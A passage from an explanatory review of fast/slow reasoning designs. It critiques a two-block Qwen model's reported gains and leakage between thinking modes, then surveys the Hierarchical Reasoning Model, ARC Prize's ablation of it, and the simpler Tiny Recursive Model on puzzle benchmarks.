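The gains look larger for Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 3.3% to 26.0%. However, some of the baseline's results for this model exactly match those in the 2025 paper, including an average of 593.09 tokens on MATH500, and the baseline in that paper was trained on different examples. The choice of examples can affect accuracy more than the design does. When the researchers trained the two-block version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an easier set, its accuracy on AIME 2024 with thinking off was 14.0%, compared with 44.7% in the table.

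Some leakage remained even with separate blocks, especially in models that initially tended to reason at length. The researchers suspect that the shared attention heads preserve this tendency. The quick mode's own MLP blocks could equally preserve it, since they began as copies of blocks from the same model.

The extra parameters might help even without a division by mode. To check, the researchers trained a separate model for each mode and found that the two-block model matched or beat both. This shows that sharing the attention heads does little harm, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of dividing the blocks by mode. A better control would keep two blocks and give each a random half of the questions, mixing both modes. If leakage fell just as much, the division between fast and slow wouldn't be the reason for the drop.

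Even a clear benefit wouldn't show that ordinary models develop such a division. Disabling the thinking block in this design would leave the quick mode intact because the designers separated the two, so that dissociation would not be evidence about a model with one block per layer. If anything, the improvement is mild evidence that ordinary training had not already separated the modes, since adding a division would have changed little if it had.

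### Puzzle solvers with two modules

The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) is built with a fast module and a slow module. It is a puzzle solver, not a language model. It has 27 million parameters and learns from about 1,000 examples to solve Sudoku, mazes and the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. It repeatedly updates its internal state instead of writing out its reasoning.

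*Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a low-level module that updates at every step and a high-level module that updates once per cycle of several steps. In two cycles of three steps each, the low-level module would update six times and the high-level module twice. "Fast" and "slow" therefore refer to how often each module updates. Both modules contribute to every answer, whether the puzzle is easy or hard.

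The slow module also does not guarantee careful reasoning. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) examines the network's fixed points, states that further updates leave unchanged. Some correspond to wrong solutions, and the network tends to settle on the first fixed point it reaches, usually the one closest to where it started.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, found in 2025 that the two-module design contributed little to the model's score. When it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the model scored within about five percentage points of the original. Most of the benefit came from an outer loop that feeds the network's result back in for refinement.

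Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, then replaced the two modules with a single network of only two layers, called the Tiny Recursive Model. It still keeps two internal states, z_L and z_H, but the same function f updates both. If x is the puzzle, the network repeats the first of these updates several times and then makes the second:

z_L ← f(z_L, z_H + x)

z_H ← f(z_H, z_L).

*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that the smaller Tiny Recursive Model scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 40.3% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Jolicoeur-Martineau also simplified other parts of the design, so sharing one network may not be what raised the score. But separate modules were clearly not necessary for these puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model is close to a working version of the reuse account, with one mechanism that runs many times and stores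 its results between runs. It doesn't show whether a language model learns a similar arrangement from text, because an ordinary transformer's forward pass has no built-in loop.
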